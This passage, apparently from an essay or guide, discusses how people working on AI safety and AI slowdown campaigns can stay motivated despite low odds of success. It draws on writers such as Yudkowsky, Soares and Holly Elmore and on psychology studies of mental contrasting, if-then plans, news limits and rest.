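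Yudkowsky and MIRI kept working after the post. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that the problem was not mainly one of getting people to listen. But MIRI later announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and in April 2026 he published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Outsiders can't tell whether the new goal helped anyone at MIRI through those years.

### Playing to your outs

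Ladish grants for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival, but he objects to the mood of "dying with dignity". When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives, which he doesn't find inspiring. A reader of Yudkowsky's post reacted similarly and doubted that anyone could fight as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future.

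His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is slightly behind can limit the damage and hope to recover, but one who is far behind will almost always lose that way. She should look for what players call an out, a development that could still win her the game, such as drawing a particular card or her opponent failing to draw one. She should then play as if it will happen. She knows she will probably lose, but she pays close attention until the game is over.

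Ladish thinks that playing to one's outs (the remaining ways to succeed) is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's and differs only in its connotations. For people seeking an AI slowdown, an out might be a serious incident that makes Congress willing to act, provided that someone has a good bill ready. Outs can be hard to find, so playing to them may mean spending most of one's time looking for a plan that could work.

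This could invite the wishful thinking Yudkowsky warned about, and Ladish admits the risk. In response, he distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right in any successful plan. There are probably several such things, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to go right.

The answer works if the other things are unlikely but not close to impossible. In the earlier example of an international agreement, four things had to go right, and the campaigner put the chance of all four at 1 percent. If she raises the chance of effective inspection from 50 to 75 percent, the total rises to 1.5 percent. She doesn't have to believe that China will accept. But if China's chance of accepting were 0.25 percent instead of 25, the same work would add 0.005 percentage points instead of 0.5, so she still has to estimate the chances of the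 things she isn't working on.

The card game is misleading in one respect, because a narrow defeat in Magic counts the same as a crushing one, so a losing player gives up nothing by gambling. But a campaigner who rejects a modest law because only a full treaty would bring success may lose months of extra time for alignment research. Ladish does say that the real world is more complex than Magic and that playing to your outs doesn't justify carrying out bad plans.

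Ladish also enjoys thinking about how good the future could be, and no longer lets his mood follow the state of the world. People who think constant fear is the proper response to the danger may see this as denial. Greenberg has a useful question for them, from the psychiatrist David Burns. If you had a dial that controlled how much fear you felt, where would you set it? Rodriguez had felt that her fear was proportionate, but she realised she would turn it far down, though not to zero. She could do that without changing her estimate of the risk.

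### Tragic commitment

Geoffrey Miller, in his comment on *Fighting without hope*, recommends the courage of heroes in older, tragic stories, who get up after being knocked down, lose to an overwhelming enemy, and are magnificent anyway, whereas Hollywood heroes get knocked down in the second act and triumph in the third. Miller wants people who work on extinction risks to be ready to go down fighting like the tragic heroes, even if carrying on seems utterly irrational.

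He cites the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the economist Robert Frank, who have studied why people bind themselves to act against their immediate interests. Frank argues that emotions make promises and threats believable. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a safer business partner than someone who weighs every chance to cheat, and someone known to take revenge whatever the consequences is a less attractive victim. Nesse distinguishes commitments enforced from outside, such as by a contract, from subjective commitments, which rest on emotion and reputation. Both think commitment benefits the person who makes it largely because other people notice it and change their behaviour.

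A visible commitment to keep fighting for a slowdown might have such an effect, but a private vow does not. A senator's staff have more reason to spend a year on a bill if the group supporting it will still exist next year, and an AI company can't just wait for that group to lose interest. So the research gives a campaign a reason to show that it will last. It doesn't establish whether heroic resolve helps a tired person work, which is mainly what Miller wants from such resolve.

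Miller also argues that people can talk themselves into despair, and that a commitment keeps them going until they learn more, find a new strategy or get help. Someone who gave up on a federal law in March 2023, when he wrote, would have missed the serious proposals that reached Congress in 2026. But this is only one favourable case, and we hear less about people who waited for help that never came.

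Staying in a job to wait for better odds is also only worthwhile if someone who left couldn't easily return in time. Suppose a campaigner would be more useful now testing AI companies' safeguards, but expects that a serious incident would suddenly make her campaign the more useful job. If she could return within a week of the incident, she should do the testing until then. But if she would need a year to rebuild her contacts, and Congress would lose interest after six months, she has a reason to stay.

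Persisting with AI safety work despite long odds can be rational. A researcher deciding whether to stay can include the value of being ready in her estimate, but if the estimate still favours leaving, a heroic story about persistence doesn't justify staying. Commitment is most useful when she has calmly decided that staying is right and knows she will doubt that decision during a bad week.

Miller's approach probably suits people who respond to loyalty and stories. But it turns every defeat into another chance to show courage, so no defeat ever counts against the plan. Committing to the cause is safer than committing to one way of serving it. The choice of hero also matters. Akash draws strength from Irena Sendler, who helped smuggle Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. She is a better model for most campaigners than a Spartan who dies at his post, because each child she got out was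 a success even though she couldn't stop the Holocaust.

### Examining the odds once

Some people lose motivation because they keep reconsidering whether they will succeed. In *Maintaining motivation in difficult times*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, records his advice to a friend who faced a long and difficult task. He tells people to examine the task closely once, calculating the odds, checking that the attempt is worth making, and searching for an easier way. If they find no easier way, they commit to the work, and the part of them that worries about failure "steps aside" until a set date. When doubts still come, they remind themselves that they expected the task to be difficult.

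Because this is hard to describe, Soares also suggests writing a letter by hand to one's future self. In it, the writer states the chance of failure, explains that the attempt is worth making anyway, and gives the date when the effort will end. Soares had done this twice. When things got particularly tough, he was grateful to know that he had put himself in that position on purpose.

Soares recommends preparing for failure before stepping aside. The person imagines the worst outcome in detail, warns the people they would dread telling about it, and arranges whatever help they would need. The idea is that people panic less about a failure they know they can handle. This works for a lost job or a failed bill. Soares concedes that nobody can arrange a fallback for the end of the world, but he still expects people to perform better if they aren't panicking.

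A small experiment suggests that preparing for things to go wrong helps some people and not others. In 1996, Stacie Spencer and Julie Norem had students throw darts after different kinds of mental preparation. Habitual pessimists did best after imagining mistakes and how they would recover from them, while habitual optimists did best after relaxing. Throwing darts is very different from working on AI policy, but Soares also warns that his advice may be the opposite of what some readers need.

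It is also of limited use in a slowdown campaign, which may go on for a decade, because Soares was writing about efforts that last weeks or months. The odds can change a lot between reviews. A campaigner who set the question aside in June 2026 for a year would have relied on an outdated estimate through OpenAI's pauses and the November elections. She can avoid this by choosing a review date a few months away and moving it up only for events she has named in advance, such as a vote on one of the bills in Congress, and not because she is in a bad mood.

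### Taking attention off the outcome

In *Solemn Courage*, the forum writer aysja (2026) describes working on a book connected with the danger from AI and repeatedly forgetting why. The sentences look small, and it seems absurd that they could do anything about such a threat. When the doubt passes, the danger is as great as before and aysja may still be unable to affect it, but this turns out to have little bearing on the writing. Aysja cares about the outcome but is motivated by something else.

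Finding motivation in something other than the outcome could help people whose daily work is far removed from any result. But they may then not notice if their work isn't helping, so they would still need to ask now and then whether it is the right work to do.

Courage can also run out. In *Solemn Courage*, aysja recalls that during long covid it seemed impossible to have ever been brave, because courage takes capacity and the illness was using all of it. Remembering Frodo, the small hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, helped, but slowly. When every way of thinking about the odds has stopped helping, it is worth considering the possibility of illness before looking for a better one.

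In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky returned to the question of how to live while expecting disaster. Journalists often ask him how he copes. He has three methods, but doubts they will work for almost anyone else.

Yudkowsky writes fiction, and he doesn't want to become the character who goes mad as the world ends, because he finds that character too clichéd. He also refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. He remembers someone who had expected to build a human-level AI and who, after talking to him, agonised about having almost destroyed the world. The person had been nowhere near doing so, but Yudkowsky was more bothered that they had found a new way to be the main character.

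His last method is simply to decide to stay sane. He compares it to getting out of bed, which he does by picturing himself getting up and letting his body carry it out. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't lying to himself about what is likely. Likewise, he never rehearses the idea that he will fall apart when things get worse. He suspects people sometimes do foolish things under stress because they expected to.

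Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the post, said this sort of advice had helped him be less melodramatic. Another reader pointed out that sanity requires knowing what to do as well as what to avoid. People who have always found meaning in leaving something behind may not know how to live if there will be nobody to leave it to. A third reader objected that a journalist's question might be a real chance to inform the public, and that Yudkowsky could miss it by dismissing the person who asked.

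Yudkowsky's methods seem best suited to people who notice that they have begun to perform their distress. For others, the methods could hide an illness or a grief that needs attention. He calls going crazy because the world is ending a "skill issue", but he partly guards against this danger by saying that someone whose trouble comes from brain chemistry may need medication and may not be able to think their way out.

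### Choosing among them

No one seems to have tested any of these approaches in a controlled trial or compared one with another. The evidence for them is personal reports, mostly from the people who proposed them. In the argument over *Death with Dignity*, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI sensibly advised trying different attitudes and keeping whichever works, because people's minds differ. The table gives a starting point, based on what each approach requires of people.

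| What gets in the way | What to try | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that nothing could make a difference | Acting for the worlds where effort matters | Quoting better odds than one believes |
| Progress that still rounds to zero | Counting improvements in the odds | Valuing noble gestures |
| Finding talk of dignity depressing | Playing to your outs | Gambling away a partial success |
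| Wanting to quit after every defeat | A commitment to the cause | Never counting a defeat as evidence |
| Checking the odds every day | Setting the question aside until a date | Missing important news |
| Work that feels far from any result | Solemn courage | Not noticing that the work is useless |
| Distress that has become a performance | Yudkowsky's refusal of drama | Hiding an illness |

Someone who wants to test one of these approaches can write down their estimate of success, then use the approach for two weeks and record how many hours they spend on the task they most often avoid. They can then try a different approach for two weeks for comparison. The result will be rough, because a deadline or a good night's sleep can easily affect the hours more than an attitude does. But if the hours don't rise at all, there is little reason to keep even an approach that sounds moving.

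They should also estimate the odds again at the end, preferably before looking at their old estimate. If the new estimate is higher and they can't name an event that raised it, the approach has changed their forecast as well as their mood, and they should return to the old estimate.

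## Daily habits that keep effort up

Kat Woods recommends that people who feel hopeless spend one to three minutes a day picturing scenarios in which their plan works. They can set an alarm, do it while brushing their teeth, or leave a notebook on the dinner table and write the scenarios down at meals. Woods reasons that people dwell on bad possibilities by default, so they have to bring the good ones to mind on purpose.

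She chose this technique from experience, as Akash chose the aids listed in *Fighting without hope*. Hardly anyone has tested such techniques on people who expect their work to fail, so most of the evidence comes from students, patients and office workers.

### Picturing success

In the 1990s, Lien Pham and Shelley Taylor asked students to spend five minutes a day before an exam picturing either a high grade or themselves studying. Those who pictured studying studied more and scored higher. Picturing the grade didn't help. This is probably the closest test of Woods's exercise, and it supports imagining the work rather than the result.

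Other experiments suggest that imagining the result can do harm. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) describes four. In one, women imagined wearing fashionable high heels. Those who pictured everything going wonderfully had lower systolic blood pressure afterwards than those whose fantasies raised doubts. Systolic pressure rises when the body prepares for effort. In another, students who imagined an ideal week ahead felt less energetic than students with neutral daydreams, and those who felt less energetic tended to get less done that week. Kappes and Oettingen suggest that people enjoy the imagined success as if they already had it, and relax. The loss of energy was larger when the fantasy was about a more pressing need.

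Oettingen and Reininger (2016) describe four studies in which people with stronger unmet needs, from water to meaning in life, produced more positive fantasies about satisfying them. Someone desperate for an unlikely AI slowdown may therefore be the most inclined to daydream about it and lose the most energy by doing so.

Oettingen (2012) distinguishes expectations, or beliefs about what will happen, from fantasies, in which people freely imagine a future they want. Optimistic expectations usually go with more effort. When she and Doris Mayer followed German graduates looking for work, those who expected to find a job received more offers over the next two years, while those who fantasised more about finding one sent fewer applications and received fewer offers. A campaigner who gives her plan a 5 percent chance can't honestly expect it to succeed, and fantasising about success is a poor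 substitute.

Still, Woods wants to relieve hopelessness, and the exercise may do that for a while. PsyPost's *Positive fantasies about the future predict symptoms of depression* describes four studies in which students and children who fantasised more had fewer depressive symptoms at the time but more later. Nobody assigned the fantasies at random, so they may not have caused the later symptoms. Nobody has tested the three-minute daily exercise in people who otherwise imagine only disaster, either. Anyone who likes the exercise can make it safer by picturing how the success comes about. For example, a campaigner could picture a congressional aide ringing the week after an incident to ask for a bill, which she can send because she finished the section on inspections this Thursday.

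### Contrasting the goal with the obstacle

Oettingen's alternative is mental contrasting, in which people name an important wish, imagine having achieved it, and then think about what in their present situation stands in the way (Oettingen, Marquardt and Gollwitzer, 2012). They have to keep to that order because people who begin with the obstacle don't come to see it as something between them and the goal, according to Wittleder, Kappes and colleagues (2020) in *Mental contrasting spurs energy by changing implicit evaluations of obstacles*.

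Mental contrasting, which means imagining a goal and then the obstacles to it, makes people act on their expectations. This is a serious problem when success is unlikely. In *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) reported four experiments in which people who contrasted became strongly committed if their prospects were good and weakly committed if they were poor. People who only fantasised, or only thought about the obstacles, stayed moderately committed whatever their prospects.

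If these results apply to a campaigner who pictures a verified treaty between the United States and China, and then thinks about the obstacles in Congress, in Beijing and in inspections, she will end up less committed than if she had only pictured the treaty. Oettingen counts this as a benefit, because people who let go of hopeless wishes can pursue better ones. That makes sense for someone who wants to be a film star, but contrasting adjusts commitment to the chance of success without accounting for how much success is worth. A person who has concluded that a 1 percent chance justifies a year's work could lose her commitment without learning anything new.

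She can avoid this by using mental contrasting on a nearer goal that she will probably reach. Her wish might be to send a draft to two readers by Thursday, and the obstacle might be that she opens the news at nine and is then too upset to write. Oettingen, Mayer and Brinkmann (2010) tested the method on everyday goals like this in *Mental Contrasting of Future and Reality*. They randomly assigned middle managers in health care either to contrast the desired future with present obstacles or only to imagine that future. Two weeks later, the managers who contrasted reported managing their time and decisions better than the others did. The study relied on self-reports and covered only a short period.

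It may also help the campaigner to begin with a task she expects to do well. Sevincer, Busatta and Oettingen (2014), in *Mental Contrasting and Transfer of Energization*, found that the energy people gained from mental contrasting about one task, measured by blood pressure, carried over into effort on an unrelated one. *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low expectancy tasks* (2023) applies the idea to tasks people expect to do badly, where they would otherwise hold energy back. She could use mental contrasting on an easy letter, write it, and go straight to the section she dreads. But these were laboratory tasks lasting minutes, and most of the research on mental contrasting comes from Oettingen and her collaborators.

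### If-then plans

Contrasting identifies an obstacle, and an if-then plan specifies how to respond to it. Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the technique, has people link a situation to an action: "If I sit down with my coffee at 9:15, I will open the draft and write one sentence." When the situation arises, they don't have to decide whether to begin, so they have less time to wonder whether the work is pointless.

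Psychologists often report the size of an effect as *d*, or the nearly identical *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. At 0.2, the average person who uses a technique does better than 58 percent of those who don't, and at 0.5, better than 69 percent. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average *d* of 0.65. In 2024 Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague pooled 642 tests and found averages from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome measured. Guoxia Wang and colleagues analyzed plans combined with contrasting in 2021 and found a *g* of 0.34. It was 0.47 when an experimenter guided people and 0.28 when they followed written instructions, so a reader trying the method alone should expect 0.28 at best.

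These numbers are impressive for something that takes a minute, but the plans don't always work. When Mariana Carrera and colleagues had new gym members plan the times of their visits, they went about as often as members who had made no plan. Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller found that planning helped people with one goal but not people with six, apparently because making six plans reminded them how much they had to do. Planning also helps little when someone only half wants the goal.

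If-then plans seem the best of these habits for work whose outcome may stay unknown for years. Many of the studies measured whether people did what they had planned, which a campaigner can check every day. This also means that a plan will keep her at a useless task as reliably as at a useful one. She can also write a plan for handling her doubts: "If I think none of this matters, I will add the thought to my list for the next review and finish the paragraph."

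### Choosing work one enjoys

Woods advises people to pick a strategy whose daily work they like, so that they will at least have enjoyed themselves if it fails. Several of Akash's aids are similar, such as recalling the wonder of first reading about threats to humanity, or noticing the pleasure of a new idea, which is like uncovering another part of the map in a game.

Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach told some gym visitors to choose the exercise they would enjoy most and others to choose the most effective one. The first group did about 50 percent more repetitions. In another study, people who enjoyed working on their New Year's resolutions kept at them longer, but the importance of the resolution made little difference. Importance had presumably helped them choose the resolution, as it helps people choose to work on AI safety.

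People can enjoy work that is unlikely to succeed, because the enjoyment comes while they do it and doesn't depend on what Congress does later. But enjoyment can also lead them to choose the wrong work. Someone who loves writing essays may keep writing them when the campaign needs someone to call committee offices. It is safer to choose the useful task first and then make it more pleasant, for example by making the calls alongside a friend who is also calling. If two projects look about equally valuable, she can take the one she likes more.

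### Goals within one's control

One commenter on *Fighting without hope* suggests asking each morning how to make today a success. The answer has to be something the person controls, such as sending a senator's office a one-page summary by four, rather than getting the senator to co-sponsor a bill.

In their study of small wins, Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer collected nearly 12,000 diary entries from 238 people working on creative projects in seven companies. People made some progress on 76 percent of their best days and had a setback on 13 percent. The progress was often minor. But a good mood can also make people more productive, and the diaries can't separate that effect from the effect of progress on mood.

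Experiments on recording progress provide stronger evidence. Benjamin Harkin and colleagues pooled 138 of them in 2016. Getting people to monitor their progress made them more likely to reach their goals (*d* = 0.40), and it worked better when they wrote the results down or reported them to others. Most of these people could measure their progress in units such as kilograms or kilometres, but a campaigner who counts pages may start writing pages that nobody needs. She can guard against that by also recording one outside response each week, such as a question from an aide or an objection from a lawyer, even if it is discouraging.

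A small win can also become an excuse to stop. Fishbach and Ravi Dhar led some dieters to feel they had made good progress, and 85 percent of them then took a chocolate bar instead of an apple, compared with 58 percent of the others. If the campaigner marks a win at eleven in the morning, she should write down the next step before she celebrates.

Progress on research is harder to track because the task keeps changing. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Holden Karnofsky draws on his years investigating charities at GiveWell, which he co-founded. He recommends working from an outline, expecting it to change, and repeatedly estimating the finishing date from the pace so far rather than the original hope. In its first year, GiveWell planned to publish recommendations in five areas by Thanksgiving. After all-night sessions, it published the first in early December and finished the last in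 about May. Karnofsky concluded that he and his colleague had worked hard enough but had no idea how much work there was, so he now treats an early deadline as a date for setting a better one.

He also describes drafting a 15-page document in 11 hours. He spends four hours failing to write the first paragraph and another hour failing to get past it, then writes the last 14 pages in four hours. Someone who quit after the third hour would conclude that she had lost her motivation. This is one person's experience, and he could tell a slow start from a failing project only because he remembered finishing many similar documents. A written log would give a newcomer the same information sooner.

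### Hopeful or admired company

Woods tells people to spend more time with hopeful friends, and perhaps to ask friends who feel hopeless to talk about that less, without abandoning them. She also recommends biographies of people who won against the odds and a film about the campaign against the slave trade. Akash instead looks for people with work ethic, honesty and fighting spirit, and also draws on fictional characters, examples of dignified work, and MIRI's years of persistence.

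Moods spread from person to person. In a 2002 experiment, Sigal Barsade placed a trained actor in small groups of business students who had to divide a pool of bonus money. When the actor was cheerful, the others' moods improved and they cooperated more. The groups met for less than an hour, so the study doesn't show how a year among cheerful colleagues affects effort.

Woods's advice could also distort forecasts, since she recommends hopeful friends partly because people adopt the beliefs of those around them. Akash's criteria avoid most of this risk, because a colleague who expects the work to fail but still starts at nine can help others keep working without raising their estimates of success.

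Reading about inspiring lives can also discourage people. Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda had accounting students read about a brilliant graduate of their own programme. First-year students felt inspired, but students close to graduating, who no longer had time to match her, mostly didn't. A biography of an abolitionist who won after decades may therefore encourage a reader who expects to have decades, but discourage one who thinks the outcome will be settled by 2030. Biographers also prefer to write about people who succeeded, so their books don't show how likely success is.

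### Limits on news

Spencer Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that people who have to follow AI choose a few sources they trust to report what matters, and ignore the rest. He thinks constant checking keeps people afraid, and gave the example of a friend who fears flying but flies regularly, always after studying the weather reports. As a result, the friend learns only that flying is safe if he checks. Greenberg guesses that at least 97 percent of the time, a stressful article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

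In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The users gained about an hour a day and felt slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations, but knew less about current events. Less drastic limits may work better. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different schedules of phone notifications for two weeks. Those who received them in three batches a day reported being more attentive and less stressed than those who received them as usual. Those who received none became more anxious.

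A campaigner has more to lose by missing news than most of these people did. After an accident at an AI company, senators might take her calls for a few days. So she could read two newsletters at fixed times and ask a colleague to call her if one of three specified events happens, such as a committee scheduling a vote on her bill.

### Planned rest

One of Greenberg's respondents described swinging between frantic overwork and exhausted procrastination. Greenberg compares this to sprinting for a whole race, which is how runners get injured. In his formula, output is time multiplied by efficiency and by the importance of the task. A campaigner who works 60 hours at 70 percent of her full efficiency does the equivalent of 42 fully efficient hours. If she works 45 hours at full efficiency, she gets more done and has 15 more hours free.

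The economist John Pencavel found that the output of British munitions workers in the First World War rose in step with their hours up to about 49 a week, and that they produced hardly more in 70 hours than in 56. Researchers can't count their output like shells, but fatigue probably harms work such as research or writing laws at least as much. Karnofsky thinks a few solid hours a day is often realistic early in an open-ended project, and he opposes heroic efforts to catch up.

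Patricia Albulescu and colleagues pooled 22 samples in 2022 and found that breaks of up to ten minutes made people feel more energetic (*d* = 0.36) but didn't reliably improve their performance. For longer rest, Greenberg suggests replacing an activity people regret with one that meets the same need and that they're glad to have done. Someone who scrolls to rest could try a walk or a call to a friend, but useful reading wouldn't give them the rest they need. His respondents also advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field, and Greenberg has attended parties in the San Francisco area where every conversation was about AI.

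Some people have stopped doing anything they enjoy. In behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, they list activities they used to like, predict how much they will enjoy one, do it, and rate it afterwards. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted. David Ekers and colleagues pooled 26 randomised trials in 2014 and found a fairly large effect on depression compared with control groups (an effect size of 0.74). Participants didn't have to decide whether life had a point before they started, which is encouraging for people whose gloom is about the world, though the trials measured symptoms rather than work.

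Other commenters on *Fighting without hope* recommended sleep, exercise, meditation, prayer and listing ten things to be grateful for. Woods doubts that exercise or meditation can cure hopelessness. She may be right if the hopelessness comes from the forecast, but poor sleep still makes people work worse. The gratitude list is harmless, but its effect is small. In a 2016 analysis, Don Davis and colleagues found that gratitude exercises improved well-being by only 0.17 standard deviations compared with other activities.

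### Replacing guilt with other motives

Many people in the field work hard because they would feel guilty if they didn't. Greenberg borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, between "dirty fuel", such as self-criticism and fear of judgement, and "clean fuel", such as curiosity, friendship or enthusiasm. Greenberg admits that dirty fuel often works, which makes people afraid to give it up, so he suggests trying clean fuel on small, low-stakes tasks first. Someone who reads about chip inspections for fear of looking ignorant could start with whatever interests her about the subject. If nothing does, she could study it with a colleague.

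Joshua Howard and colleagues pooled 344 samples of students in 2021 and found that those who worked from guilt or pride tended to persist but also to have worse mental health. Students who worked because they valued the subject persisted more, and didn't tend to have worse mental health. These findings are correlations. In an experiment by Juliana Breines and Serena Chen, students failed a hard vocabulary test. Those who then read a note encouraging them to be kind to themselves about it studied longer for the next test than the others did. So being kind to oneself after a failure needn't reduce effort, at least within a single study session.

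An AI safety campaigner may get no sign that extra effort is helping, unlike a student who studies longer and soon gets a better mark. Guilt is an especially bad substitute for that feedback, because no amount of work on human survival ever seems to be enough. She can decide on Monday, while she is calm, how much work will be enough for the week, and refuse to reconsider on Thursday night.

### Therapy, coaching and peer groups

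Greenberg asked his respondents what had helped them most. Therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family were the most common answers among people who had tried them. We can't infer from this how much they helped, because people usually seek therapy when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. But randomised trials show that therapy and medication relieve depression and anxiety.

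The evidence on coaching is thinner. The commenter who recommended it on *Fighting without hope* disclosed being a coach. In 2023, Erik de Haan and Viktor Nilsson pooled 37 randomised trials of workplace coaching and found an effect size of *g* = 0.59. But much of that rests on people's ratings of themselves, which may be generous after hours with a sympathetic coach.

The nonprofit Rethink Wellbeing runs the CBT Lab, a 12-week group programme for people committed to doing a lot of good. Five or six participants meet online for 90 minutes a week with a trained volunteer and practise cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A clinical psychologist supervises. The programme takes four to five hours a week and is free, apart from a deposit that participants get back if they attend and fill in the surveys.

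Rethink Wellbeing has claimed that participants gain 4 to 8 productive hours a week, but its figures vary. It reported 5 to 9 hours for 42 participants in 2023, and later advertised about 8 extra working hours, about 6 of them "impactful". It measured the gain itself, using a standard questionnaire in which participants estimated their working hours and how much their health interfered with their work.

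In the 2023 group, average working time rose from 23 hours a week before the programme to 28 after it. Participants also reported a drop of 13 percentage points in how much mental health problems impaired their work, equivalent to about 3.6 hours of a 28-hour week. Together, the gains come to 8.6 hours a week, but most of that comes from longer hours in a group that had been working little more than half of a full-time week. A campaigner who already works 50 hours a week is unlikely to gain as much, and working even longer would probably be undesirable.

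*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) followed 218 participants over three years of the programme and found moderate improvements in productivity (0.37 to 0.52) and mental health after 12 weeks. The study had no control group and compared people with their own earlier answers, so these figures include any improvement that would have happened without the programme. The evaluation has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors, Inga Grossmann, is Rethink Wellbeing's study director.

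Rethink Wellbeing had hoped to run a randomised trial in 2024. It instead let participants choose between versions of the programme, according to a copy of the registry record on the website Syfrah (2024). Rethink Wellbeing calls this a "controlled clinical trial", but acknowledges that there was no untreated group and that the results are not causal estimates. The versions produced similar results, though with 37 to 57 people in each, real differences could easily have gone unnoticed. But people in the standard groups attended 81 percent of sessions, compared with 51 percent in a version with less guidance.

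At five hours a week, the programme takes about 60 hours. If it adds four productive hours a week from then on, participants recover that time in 15 weeks, but if it adds only one, they need more than a year. Someone who is anxious or low has a good reason to join anyway, because guided self-help of this kind relieves symptoms in randomised trials. The benefit is unproven for someone who feels well and only wants to get more done.

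### A worked week

Suppose a campaigner is drafting the part of a bill that would let inspectors visit data centres. She has already decided that the work is worth doing. Her week might look like this:

| Day | Work | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Three hours of drafting, then meetings | Sets the week's goal, contrasts it with the main obstacle, and writes one if-then plan |
| Tuesday | Three hours of drafting, then calls to committee offices with a colleague | Reads two newsletters at four o'clock |
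| Wednesday | Three hours of drafting, then email | Has dinner with friends who don't work on AI |
| Thursday | Sends the draft to two readers | Writes down the next step before celebrating |
| Friday | Routine work until three | Reads the newsletters, then records hours drafted and one outside response |
| Weekend | None | Goes walking, with the news off |

Her goal for the week is to send the draft by Thursday evening, which she thinks is 80 percent likely. The obstacle is that she reads about AI before starting and then can't concentrate, so she plans to leave her phone in the kitchen when she pours her coffee.

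On Wednesday she writes nothing for two hours and decides that the bill is hopeless. She adds the thought to her list for the monthly review and tries again, and 40 minutes later she has a page. On Thursday she still doesn't know who pays for inspections. Karnofsky advises against leaving a gap marked "to do", so she writes her best guess in two sentences and sends the draft. On Friday a reader tells her that the guess is wrong. She records the objection as that week's outside response and corrects the draft on Monday rather than Saturday.

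### A four-week trial of one technique

She then tests whether contrasting helps her. She divides the 20 working days in four weeks into ten pairs of neighbouring days, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which day begins with five minutes of contrasting. She begins the other day with five minutes of rereading her notes, so that both days start with a pause. She keeps everything else the same, including the if-then plan.

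At noon each day she records how many minutes she spent drafting, how long she slept, and anything unusual, such as a fire alarm or a call from a senator's office. She doesn't judge the technique by her mood, because she could feel inspired and still avoid the draft.

She has to decide what counts as success before she starts. She will keep contrasting if she drafts for longer on the contrasting day in at least eight of the ten pairs and the average gain is at least 15 minutes. If the technique had no effect, she would see eight or more such pairs by luck only about one time in 18. If she sees six or fewer, or the average gain is less than 15 minutes, she will count that as no effect and drop the technique. If she sees seven and the average gain is large enough, she can run the trial once more.

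The test will usually miss small benefits. A technique that truly gave her the better day in 60 percent of pairs would pass only about one time in six. She can accept that, since a habit she has to perform every morning should gain her more than a few minutes.

Planned rest and limits on news don't suit this design, because the benefit of a quiet Monday may last into Tuesday. She would have to alternate whole weeks, which gives only two comparisons in a month, and a useless habit would come out ahead in both by chance one time in four. For these habits, she should either run the trial for several months or decide based on the published studies and whether she minds keeping the habit.

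## Keeping a campaign going through defeats

Holly Elmore thinks that people who treat the danger from AI as a three-year emergency usually get less done than people who prepare for a long fight. She founded PauseAI US, an American group that wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, she says PauseAI US educates the public and elected officials, lobbies, and builds local groups.

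In a forum post, Elmore describes people who join and soon grow frustrated with protests, which start small and take a lot of cooperation. They would rather imagine a tweet or video going viral. One person can produce that in days, but Elmore expects it to achieve little. Her own strategy needs another three to six years, though it should bring some benefits along the way, and they tell her that this timeline shows she isn't taking the danger seriously. She suspects that many people repeat "three years" because it lets them expect an end, when they will either have succeeded or be dead. Some become so exhausted that they start to see an upside to dying. Elmore wants members to live good lives while they do their part, and to stop believing that any one of them could prevent a catastrophe alone.

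A week later, in *Cutting AI safety down to size*, she added that living in fear distorts people's forecasts. Her own sense of the risk had gradually risen to about 60 percent, which she attributed partly to real events but mainly to feeling scared and powerless every day.

Elmore's evidence is what members tell her, and she guesses at some of their motives. She also runs an organisation that needs people to stay. One reader asked whether she was giving up on the scenarios with the least time left. She answered that people who panic aren't really working on those scenarios either, and that if nothing useful can work within three years, they should do things that take longer. This is a good answer to someone who is panicking, but not to a calm organiser who has a useful plan for the next 18 months and thinks everyone should work as hard as they can on it.

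Whether a sprint makes sense depends on how fast it drives people away. In an invented example, 20 volunteers work 50 weeks a year. They can work 10 hours a week, with a tenth leaving each year, or 16 hours a week, with half leaving each year.

| Time until the outcome is clear | Total hours at a steady pace | Total hours in a sprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 years | 19,000 | 24,000 |
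| 3 years | 27,100 | 28,000 |
| 4 years | 34,400 | 30,000 |
| 6 years | 46,900 | 31,500 |

The sprint is better if everything is over within three years. If the organiser is wrong, she has 10 volunteers left in the second year and two or three in the fourth. She can avoid much of this risk by sprinting for a few weeks at a time, when a committee is about to vote or an accident has made senators willing to listen, and then giving people time off.

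### Why people join and why they stay

Psychologists have mostly studied why people join protests. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 182 samples and compared three motives: a sense of injustice, especially anger about how one's group is treated; group efficacy, the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together; and identity, the sense of belonging to the group. Each motive's correlation with collective action was between 0.34 and 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Identifying with a movement predicted collective action better than identifying with the disadvantaged group it fights for.

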